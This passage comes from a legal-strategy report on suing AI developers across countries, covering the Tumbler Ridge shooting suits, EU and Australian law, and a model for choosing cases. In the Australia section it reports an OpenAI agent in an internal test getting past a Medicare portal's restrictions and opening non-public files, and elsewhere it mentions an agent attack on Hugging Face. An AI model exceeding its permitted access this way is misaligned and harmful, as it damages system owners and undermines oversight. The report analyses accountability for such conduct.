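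The evidence that private suits influenced prosecutors is stronger. Iowa's petition cites the suits parents have filed. Oregon's complaint describes the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents sued in November 2025. The families' lawyers obtained the chat logs and put them on the public record, and the states built on that work. Helping prosecutors in this way may be the most dependable indirect benefit of a well-documented complaint.

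### Opposition from the White House and industry

President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI regulation has not deterred Republican attorneys general, who brought most of the state suits against OpenAI. ABC Color's *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Florida, under a Republican governor, has fought AI companies despite the order. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a provision preempting state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They agree more broadly that states should be free to act than on what states should do.

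White House opposition still matters because it makes federal agencies less likely to help and gives companies a more sympathetic place to make their case. In September 2026 the administration organised a voluntary safety pact signed by OpenAI and other developers. Engadget says it is unclear whether the pact has made AI development safer. In court, a company can cite the pact as evidence that the government is already handling the problem, and a state can reply that nobody can enforce it.

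Developers sometimes support regulation. OpenAI backed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that could force it to change how it designs its products, and has repeatedly said it wants rules that apply to the whole industry. xAI has been more combative, suing to stop a Minnesota law that only one legislator voted against. A plaintiff can expect a developer to bargain over protections for children, which its competitors will have to adopt too, and to fight much harder against an order that would slow only its own research.

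## How the criteria change from country to country

Chatbots and AI agents harm people in many countries, but most of the companies a litigator would sue are American. Victims abroad can therefore sometimes choose between courts at home and in the United States, and the choice affects who can sue, what they can prove and how much they can win. The table compares five places as of early December 2026.

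| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Injured people, states, some nonprofits | Injured people and approved consumer bodies; only the Commission enforces the rules on models | Injured people; groups mostly by opting in | Injured people, opt-out class actions, governments for their own costs | Injured people, opt-out class actions; anyone can seek an order against deception |
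| Evidence a court can compel | Broad documents and sworn questioning | Usually little; more in product cases under the new directive | Documents, rarely questioning before trial | Documents and usually one company witness | Documents, if the judge allows |
| Immunities | Section 230 and free speech, both disputed for chatbots | Hosting exemption, which fits chatbots poorly | Similar hosting exemption | No general immunity | Limited hosting protections |
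| Who pays the costs | Each side, usually | Usually the loser, often on a fixed scale | The loser, except in most injury claims | The loser pays part | The loser pays part |
| Government support | Many states are suing; the White House opposes state AI laws | The Commission has enforced model rules since August | No general AI statute | British Columbia is itself a plaintiff | New regulator and offences planned |

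The costs rule matters most to nonprofits. A small group that sues OpenAI in California and loses usually pays only its own legal costs, but in London it might also owe the company millions of pounds. For a bereaved family, damages and evidence usually matter more, and on both points the United States is the better place to sue.

### Canada and the Tumbler Ridge suits

The shooter in Tumbler Ridge hit 12-year-old Maya Gebala three times, leaving her with a brain injury and paralysis on one side of her body. In March 2026, Gebala's family sued OpenAI in British Columbia's trial court. They soon withdrew the case and in April joined other families in suing in federal court in San Francisco.

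One of their lawyers, John Rice, explained the move in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026). British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly compensates relatives for money the dead person would have provided, so parents who lose a child can recover almost nothing. Canada's Supreme Court capped survivors' damages for pain and suffering in the 1970s, and the cap is now about C$475,000. The largest punitive award in a Canadian civil case is C$1.5 million, which is trivial to a company that raised more than $100 billion in its latest funding round. California generally does not cap damages for pain and suffering, and parents there can claim for the loss of a child's love and companionship.

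Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued on September 2 (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). He promised the plaintiffs his government's full support and said the province would join them if that did not hinder the families.

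The province filed its own suit on September 21, together with the local school district. It accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. It wants an injunction and the cost of building a new school. Attorney General Niki Sharma said that OpenAI had learned of the danger in California, and that a case there could also change how the industry handles safety, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. This gives the families unusually strong backing, because their government shares the litigation and its costs.

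#### Which country should hear the cases

OpenAI now faces 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, all before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, and wants her to send them to Canada. American judges can dismiss a case if a foreign court is clearly more convenient, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could explain what caused the shooting are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot order them to testify.

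The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. The province adds that the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal review are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The two sides are describing different parts of the case, because evidence of what OpenAI knew is mostly in California, while evidence of whether a warning would have prevented the attack is mostly in Canada.

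The low damages in British Columbia may be a weaker reason to keep the families' cases in the US than one would expect. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court let a judge send claims over a Scottish air crash to Scotland, although Scottish law was less favourable to the victims' families. Worse law abroad ordinarily counts for little unless it leaves the plaintiff with practically no remedy. Parents of a child who died can argue that British Columbia's law does this. Gebala's family would find that harder to argue, because Canadian courts compensate survivors, and survivors' families can claim more than bereaved parents can.

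OpenAI's location helps all the plaintiffs. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states revived a suit that Peruvian villagers had brought in Los Angeles, giving weight to the company being headquartered there.

Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee Californian damages, because the judge could still apply Canadian law. The best precedent for the plaintiffs is *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), in which a Mexican family sued over a death on a California road. Mexican law limited the damages, but California's Supreme Court refused to apply the limit because it existed to protect Mexican defendants, and none of the defendants was Mexican. The same reasoning could help the plaintiffs because OpenAI is not Canadian, but the Tumbler Ridge deaths, unlike the one in *Hurtado*, happened outside California.

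Corley will hear the motion on December 17. If she grants it, she can require OpenAI to accept the Canadian court's authority, hand over its American records and give up any defence based on the time that has passed. The plaintiffs should ask for those conditions now, as a fallback.

#### OpenAI's other motion, and the chat logs

On November 18 OpenAI also asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. The company argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the *Tarasoff* ruling about therapists and argues that ChatGPT acted as the shooter's therapist. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

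OpenAI's factual arguments may be stronger. From November 2025, the shooter's use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). These facts make this particular attack harder to foresee. They matter less if the plaintiffs can prove their allegation that two employees who reviewed the first account in 2025 recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. For now, Corley has to assume that the allegation is true.

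On December 3 Corley ordered the chat logs made public, allowing only narrow redactions such as advice on making explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the Canadian police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits disclosure of users' messages. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

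Before suing, British Columbia asked OpenAI for these conversations, and OpenAI refused. A Canadian court could also have made OpenAI hand them over to the plaintiffs. But in Canada and England, people who receive documents in a lawsuit generally cannot use them outside the case until a court has dealt with them in public. Someone who sues mainly to inform legislators or the public therefore has another reason to prefer California.

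Kyla Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* argues that legislation would be faster than the province's lawsuit. No Canadian court has decided whether a technology company must warn the police about a dangerous user, so the suit depends on an untested duty and could take years. The legislature could require such warnings in a single session. A statute would not compensate anyone for the February shooting, but the province could legislate and sue at the same time.

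### The European Union

#### The rules on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, a category that includes every frontier model. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

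The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes and restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than the maximum penalty under California's SB 53.

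The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked about safety, security and independent testing, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office titled the requests "Simple request for information". A false answer can still lead to a fine.

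Litigators will probably not see the answers, because the Act requires the office to protect confidential information. They also cannot force the office to act. The office has a public complaint tool, but it excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A member of the public can complain that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that its developer failed to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities.

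Two groups can report breaches of the model rules directly. Companies that build products on another company's model can file a reasoned complaint with evidence, and people who work with a developer can use an anonymous whistleblower channel. A nonprofit with evidence of unsafe testing should therefore look for a European business that uses the model, although few businesses will want to accuse a supplier they depend on. The nonprofit could also take its evidence to the 60 independent experts who advise the office, since the Act lets them issue formal alerts about dangerous models.

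The Hugging Face attack tested this system before it was properly running. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. National authorities share enforcement, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had named their contact points for it.

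The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, delayed most rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products until August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Since December 2, it has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

#### Product liability from December 9

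The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether to do the same. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data.

It also changes who has to prove what. Suppose a family in Lyon blames a chatbot for their daughter's death. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the judge can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the judge presumes the product was defective. Once the family has established a defect, the judge also presumes it caused the death if that kind of harm is typical of the defect.

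If the technology is so complicated that the family would face excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the death even after disclosure, they need only show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. American plaintiffs get broader discovery but have no general rule of this kind.

The directive has several limits that affect the choice of case:

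- It applies only to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. For older models, claimants will have to use rules from 1985, which don't clearly cover software. OpenAI and its rivals will probably dispute whether an update turns an old model into a new product.
- Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a company.
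- Only human beings can claim. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover the cost of repairing its servers.
- Information is not a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not liable under the old rules for printing harmful health advice. Developers will say that a chatbot's reply is also just information, so claimants should complain about features such as missing crisis safeguards.

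In most countries a developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so this defence does not reward avoiding tests, unlike the American rules that Ramakrishnan criticises.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a link between a developer's fault and the AI's output. Governments and industry disagreed about it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A company hacked by an AI agent therefore has to prove fault and causation under whichever country's law governs its claim.

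#### Actions by consumer bodies

Under the Representative Actions Directive, nonprofits that a member state has approved can sue on behalf of consumers across the EU. To get an injunction, they do not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. This is a major advantage over American federal courts, where Hunt's suit in Hawaii failed for lack of a personal injury.

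The company must still have broken one of the consumer laws on the directive's list, which now includes the AI Act. A claim that a chatbot manipulates users or hides that it is a machine fits this requirement easily. A claim that a developer ignored the risk of losing control of its models fits it less well, because a judge might see that as a danger to everyone rather than to consumers in particular. No European court has decided this question.

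European nonprofits have had mixed results in national courts. In May 2025 a German appeal court refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts. In March 2026, however, the nonprofit Offlimits won an Amsterdam court order requiring xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from producing nude images of people without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying. Unlike the Public Citizen coalition's proposed freeze on "more capable" models, the request was narrow, and outsiders can check whether xAI complies.

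Funders and campaigners in Europe are better prepared for rights cases than for cases about frontier risks. The Digital Freedom Fund runs its litigation hub mainly for the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation larger than the EU. It invites cases on data centres, discrimination, surveillance, gig work and harmful consumer practices. This list does not mention loss of control over AI, but is not meant to be exhaustive.

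#### Data-protection complaints

Anyone in the EU can complain to a data-protection regulator free of charge, and can go to court if the regulator fails to handle the complaint. These complaints have led to the most action against chatbot makers so far, but little of it has lasted.

Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 over its use of personal data and its lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy notices, an age question and a way to object to the use of personal data. In December 2024 the regulator fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The temporary block took few of the regulator's resources and changed the product more than the fine did.

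Regulators find it easier to bring cases against smaller companies. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It also blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after its developers said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

In 2025 the privacy group noyb used the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate to complain on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. But Ireland's regulator now takes the lead on OpenAI because the company has its European base there, so complainants in Norway depend on it.

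#### The hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for content they store for users until they learn that it is illegal. Like Section 230, it covers only content that someone else supplied. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact, treating the chatbot's post as the company's own statement. The order was preliminary and does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a developer will struggle to argue that it merely hosts its chatbot's output.

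A platform that distributes AI content may have more protection but also has more duties. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the platform X over sexual images made with Grok.

### The United Kingdom

Three features of English law make England a poor place for strategic cases. It still looks attractive to anyone who wants to sue Google, because Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and English courts automatically have jurisdiction over companies based there.

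In the UK, people bringing a group claim usually have to recruit each claimant. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without permission, proposing £750 for each. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because each person would have to show what damage they had suffered. Claimants can use an opt-out procedure, which includes everyone affected unless they leave, only for breaches of competition law. Subscribers could use it if developers had illegally agreed to slow development, but users harmed by a chatbot could not.

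The loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Injured people and bereaved families usually owe the defendant nothing if they bring an honest claim and lose, but a nonprofit seeking an injunction doesn't have this protection. Even a family that wins may receive little, because the fixed award for bereavement is about £15,000 and the rest depends mainly on lost financial support, as in British Columbia.

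The UK Parliament has not passed a general AI statute, so claimants have no safety rules for frontier models to cite. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, which leaves out most software that people use online. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the question. Until the law changes, a claim over a chatbot would mainly have to rely on negligence or data protection law.

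Regulators can sometimes act instead. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened an investigation into X over Grok's images in January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. But the Act concerns content on online services, so it offers little help with a complaint about unsafe tests of an AI agent.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

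In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian medicine spending as part of an internal test got past the restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files containing aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

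OpenAI discovered the breach around August 11 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. The company attributed the delay to checking the facts. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived.

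The incident has many features a litigator would look for, including an identified victim and an admission by the developer. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct effects minor, so a claim for compensation would be small.

Some experts called for a prosecution. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that the most relevant Australian federal offence requires intention and knowledge. An AI agent can't legally have either, so a prosecutor would have to prove the company's state of mind, and OpenAI says its models did things it had not intended. The prosecutor could also rely on evidence of a corporate culture that tolerated the offence, but most of that evidence would be in OpenAI's files in California.

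The Australian government chose to change the law, and on November 10 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was that agencies consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended a hack.

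Frontier developers would also have to allow independent tests of their models, manage serious risks and keep security controls in place throughout development, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Companies that reported incidents promptly would get some protection from penalties, HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports. Ramakrishnan worries that companies have an incentive to stay quiet, and this protection could reduce it.

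None of this is law yet. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the June breach. But according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents. The opposition also welcomed the new safeguards. A litigator who wanted legislation would have gained little by suing, since the government promised a bill less than two months after disclosing the breach.

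Someone who wants an injunction has a better reason to consider Australia. Under its consumer law, any person can ask a court to stop misleading conduct in business, even if the conduct did not affect them. In *Truth About Motorways* (2000), a case about traffic forecasts for a Sydney toll road, the High Court upheld an earlier version of this rule. Hunt could have met this test for standing, but he would still have needed to identify a specific misleading statement by OpenAI, and he would have risked paying OpenAI's legal costs if he lost.

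### South Korea, Brazil and China

Regulators elsewhere have also acted against developers, but their penalties vary widely. In 2023 South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then about $3,000, after a fault exposed payment details of 687 Korean users. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. A complaint there may draw attention to a problem, but the penalty is too small to deter a frontier developer.

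In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts immediately or be fined 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta complied and agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. The authority lifted the ban about two months later. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, the company changed its privacy practices and then resumed the activity that had been stopped.

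Whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service can affect what a plaintiff must prove. In China, a user asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When the user challenged it, the chatbot offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the developer in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It also held that generative AI is a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. The court found that the company had warned users and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy. OpenAI argues for the same classification in California.

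### Suing and enforcing across borders

A plaintiff who sues a foreign developer in their own country has to persuade the court that it has jurisdiction over the company. The fullest recent ruling on this comes from a copyright case in which Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario. Canadian courts require a "real and substantial connection" between the dispute and the province. They presume this connection exists if, for instance, the defendant does business in the province or committed the wrong there, but the defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

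Although OpenAI has no office in Ontario, the trial judge in *Toronto Star Newspapers et al v. OpenAI et al* (2025) found a good arguable case that several OpenAI companies did business there, based on their copying of Canadian websites, their use of Ontario users' data and their advertising to Ontario customers. The province's appeal court upheld the ruling on November 13, 2026, as Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) explains. Most of this reasoning would also apply to a suit over a suicide or a shooting, so Canadian victims can sue at home.

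The appeal court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the United States was clearly the better place for the case. OpenAI said that Canadian and American courts might reach inconsistent results. According to Oyen Wiggs' *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026), the judges replied that this mattered only if the courts might disagree about the facts of the case, not if they might answer a new legal question differently. While OpenAI argues in Ontario that a Canadian dispute belongs in the United States, it is arguing in San Francisco that another Canadian dispute belongs in Canada.

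#### Collecting a judgment

A judgment from the plaintiff's home court is only useful if the plaintiff can enforce it. Frontier developers earn money in most rich countries, so a local court can often seize their assets or subscription payments. Otherwise the plaintiff has to ask an American court to recognise the judgment. California and most other states have statutes that allow this for final awards of money, provided that the foreign court treated the defendant fairly. An Ontario compensation award would usually qualify.

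Foreign orders that control what a company does are much harder to enforce. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California to block the order in the United States because it conflicted with Section 230. OpenAI may try the same against a Canadian ruling about ChatGPT. According to HeadTopics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, the company offered no evidence in the Ontario case that a judgment would conflict with American law. A 2010 federal law also stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that would fail under the First Amendment or Section 230.

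#### Why a large fine may do less than an injunction

The US state statutes that let plaintiffs enforce foreign judgments exclude fines and penalties, so a European regulator has to collect from the company's assets in Europe. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, more than €90 million in total, but it has no European office and has resisted paying. OpenAI and Google have European subsidiaries and many customers there, so they can't ignore a fine as easily.

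Even if the company pays, it may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw a model from Europe would hurt more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. But such an order covers only the European market. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to tests on unreleased models, although the Commission can later ask how the developer assessed a model's risks. The attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

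An American court has power over the company itself, including its laboratories and executives. If a California judge orders a developer to keep its agents off other people's computers, the order can protect a server in Canberra as well as one in San Francisco. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it daily or jail the people responsible. Florida has asked a judge to restrict how OpenAI trains its models. The AI Office cannot impose such a restriction on training in the United States.

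American injunctions are also much harder to get than European regulators' orders, and no judge has yet granted one that restricts the development of a frontier model. But a litigator doesn't always have to choose one country. Federal law lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask an American court for evidence from a company located in its district. In the leading case, *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that AMD could use this law as a complainant to the European Commission, though the trial judge then refused its request for documents as too broad. A European family suing OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could ask a judge in San Francisco for the parent company's safety records, and would improve its chances by asking for a few specific documents.

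## Comparing candidate cases and deciding their order

A litigator often has several possible cases and money for only one or two. Any case that fails a threshold criterion drops out. A simple formula can help to compare the rest:

V = pW + I − (1 − p)L − C

V is the value of bringing the case, and p is the chance of winning it. W is the value of a win, L is the damage that a loss would do, and C is the cost. I is what the litigator gains whether they win or lose, such as publicity or the company's internal documents. To estimate p, the litigator multiplies the chance of getting past the legal bars by the chance of then proving the claim.

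### Four invented candidates

The table scores four suits that resemble real ones against AI developers. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary, so a score means little by itself, except that a score below zero means bringing the case is worse than bringing none.

| Suit | Passing the bars | Proof | p | W | I | L | C | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family sues over an injury | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 9.25 |
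| A state enforces its consumer-protection law | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 21 |
| A company sues over an AI agent's intrusion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 14.2 |
| A nonprofit seeks a freeze on new models | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 100 | 15 | 30 | 5 | −16.1 |

The sum for the family's case is 14 + 10 − 9.75 − 5 = 9.25. The state's case scores much higher because the state has standing and can win penalties without proving what caused a particular death. Winning the freeze would be worth more than any other win, but a 3% chance of gaining 100 has an expected value of 3, and the expected damage from losing is 29.1.

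That damage depends on which courts a loss would bind. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court, so L for the freeze suit could reasonably be 5 instead of 30, which raises its score to 8.15, almost as high as the family's. The nonprofit can partly control this number, because only the losing side can appeal. The damage stays small if it accepts a dismissal, but if it appeals and loses in a published opinion, every trial court in California has to follow that opinion. A nonprofit that uses the lower figure should therefore decide before filing that it will not appeal a bad loss, and its supporters may not like that.

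The freeze suit scores 8.15, but nearly all of its value comes from I, the publicity and political pressure it would bring. If I is 5 instead of 15, the score falls to −1.85. Publicity is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and campaigners are especially likely to overrate it.

### What the scores hide

Writing the formula as V = p(W + L) + I − L − C makes it easier to see how much a mistake about p matters. If p rises by 0.1, the intrusion suit gains 4 points, the family's suit gains 5.5, and the state's freeze suit gains 13. The state's lead is fairly safe, because its chance of winning would have to fall from 0.40 to below 0.30 before the intrusion suit overtook it. Second place is less certain, because the family's suit would score about 15 and overtake the intrusion suit if its chance of proof were 0.65 instead of 0.5. Nobody can predict a jury that precisely, so a sensible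 litigator would treat those two suits as tied.

Multiplying the two chances gives the right answer only if the litigator estimates the chance of proof assuming the case has already passed the bars. A complaint that survives a motion to dismiss usually contains specific facts that also help at trial. Estimating the two chances separately therefore tends to make p too low.

A single figure for L is too crude because the damage from losing depends on when the case is lost. A judge's ruling that a chatbot is not a product harms other families, while a jury's finding that this chatbot did not cause this death harms hardly anyone else. Suppose a loss on the law does 25 units of damage and a loss on the facts does 5. Take two cases that each have a 0.4 chance of winning. The first has a 0.5 chance of getting past the legal bars and then a 0.8 chance of proof, so its expected damage is 0.5 × 25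 + 0.1 × 5 = 13. The second has a 0.8 chance of getting past the bars and then a 0.5 chance of proof, so its expected damage is 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.

A suit's costs also come in stages. If the freeze suit costs 1 up to the motion to dismiss and 4 after it, its expected cost is 1.4 rather than 5, because it will probably end early. That improves its score by 3.6, which is not enough to raise it above zero when L is 30. But a suit that ends early will not produce any internal documents, so the value of I should be lower too.

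The values of W also depend on who assigns them. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control over AI might put W at 60 for the intrusion suit and at 10 for a state suit about teenagers. The scores become 28.6 and 5, and the ranking reverses although nothing about the courts has changed. Two organisations sharing a case should compare their figures for W before they argue about p.

Finally, the formula ignores how the outcome of one case affects another. If the nonprofit waits and the state wins its suit, judges will have accepted part of the nonprofit's argument, and the freeze suit's chance might rise from 0.03 to 0.2. Even with L at 30, it would then be worth 6. If the state loses, the nonprofit can stay out of court. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, compared with −16.1 for filing at once. This leaves out the harm from delay, which is large for anyone who expects a catastrophe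 within a few years. People who agree about the law may therefore disagree about filing now only because they disagree about how much time is left.

### A model of how precedents add up

Dutz and three co-authors model this dependence of one case on another mathematically. In their model, the high court decides cases by a fixed rule, and the lower courts have to infer a rule that fits all of its past rulings. The litigator knows how both kinds of court behave and wants cases to be decided by a particular rule.

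The litigator picks cases for the high court, usually from a limited pool, since nobody can litigate a hypothetical dispute. They aim to minimise the share of future cases that lower courts decide differently from how the litigator wants, and they can give more weight to the kinds of case they care about. This aim doesn't take into account individual clients' gains or losses.

Suppose every claim is a point on a line from 0 to 1, with stronger claims closer to 1, and future claims are spread evenly along the line. The high court has rejected a claim at 0.1 and accepted one at 0.9. Lower courts follow the nearest decided case, so they accept claims above 0.5. The high court would accept claims at 0.4 or above, and the litigator wants the lower courts to accept claims at 0.3 or above. Under the current precedents, the lower courts would reject claims between 0.3 and 0.5 that the litigator wants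 accepted, which make up a fifth of future claims.

If the litigator wins a claim at 0.5, the boundary moves to 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. This is exactly the rule the litigator wanted, although it is more generous than the high court's own rule. It lasts until the high court rules on another claim between 0.1 and 0.5. For example, a loss at 0.2 would move the boundary to 0.35.

If the litigator brings a claim at 0.35 instead, the high court rejects it and the boundary moves to 0.625. The lower courts then rule against the litigator's wishes in 32.5% of cases. No later case can fully undo this, because the weakest claim that can still win is at 0.4, and winning it would move the boundary back only to 0.375.

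#### Four surprising results

The paper makes four observations about cases on a line:

- *A certain loss can help.* Suppose the litigator wants courts to reject 95% of claims and accept the other 5%, and the high court would decide every one the opposite way. With no precedents, the lower courts in the paper's example accept everything, so they are wrong by the litigator's standard 95% of the time. The litigator brings one of the 5% and loses. The lower courts now have only that loss to copy, so they reject everything and are wrong 5% of the time.
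- *Taking the best case available at each step can do permanent damage.* A ruling may improve matters at once but lie so close to the desired boundary that no later ruling can move the boundary to the right place.
- *Planning two cases at a time isn't enough either.* Suppose the scale is the user's age, and both the high court and the litigator would protect the youngest third and the oldest third of users but not the middle third. The lower courts protect everyone. No pair of cases reduces their errors, but a win at 1/6, a loss at 1/2 and a win at 5/6 remove them completely.
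- *Things may have to get worse first.* Suppose the high court has rejected a claim at 0 and accepted one at 0.65, so the boundary is at 0.325, close to the goal of 0.3. The only available clients have claims at 0.2 and 0.4. Winning at 0.4 alone moves the boundary too far, to 0.2. Losing at 0.2 alone moves it to 0.425. Together they put it at exactly 0.3. The paper shows that this can happen even when the litigator can bring any case at all.

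The paper gives a quick method for finding the best set of cases. The litigator sorts the cases from weakest to strongest and, for each one, works out the smallest possible error if that is the strongest case they bring. Adding a stronger case changes the lower courts' rule only beyond the last case chosen, so the litigator can reuse the answers for the weaker cases. With 20 possible cases, they compare only 190 pairs instead of more than a million combinations.

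#### Cases with several features

Real claims differ in more than strength, so another version of the model gives each case several features, such as how badly the plaintiff was hurt and how much the company knew. The lower courts draw a straight line between the wins and the losses, as far as possible from both. If the litigator's goal is achievable, two cases are enough: a narrow win and a narrow loss at equal distances from the desired line. The litigator can't achieve the goal if they rank cases too differently from the high court, and may not be able to if an old ruling already covers the area where the two disagree. A plaintiff's lawyer would rarely seek a narrow loss, but a developer may provide one by fighting a weak suit to the end.

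The paper also models a high court that no longer agrees with its past rulings. The court overturns a ruling only when no single rule could fit both its new decision and all the old ones. A litigator who wants a precedent overturned therefore has to bring cases that make the old and new rulings impossible to reconcile.

#### What the model leaves out

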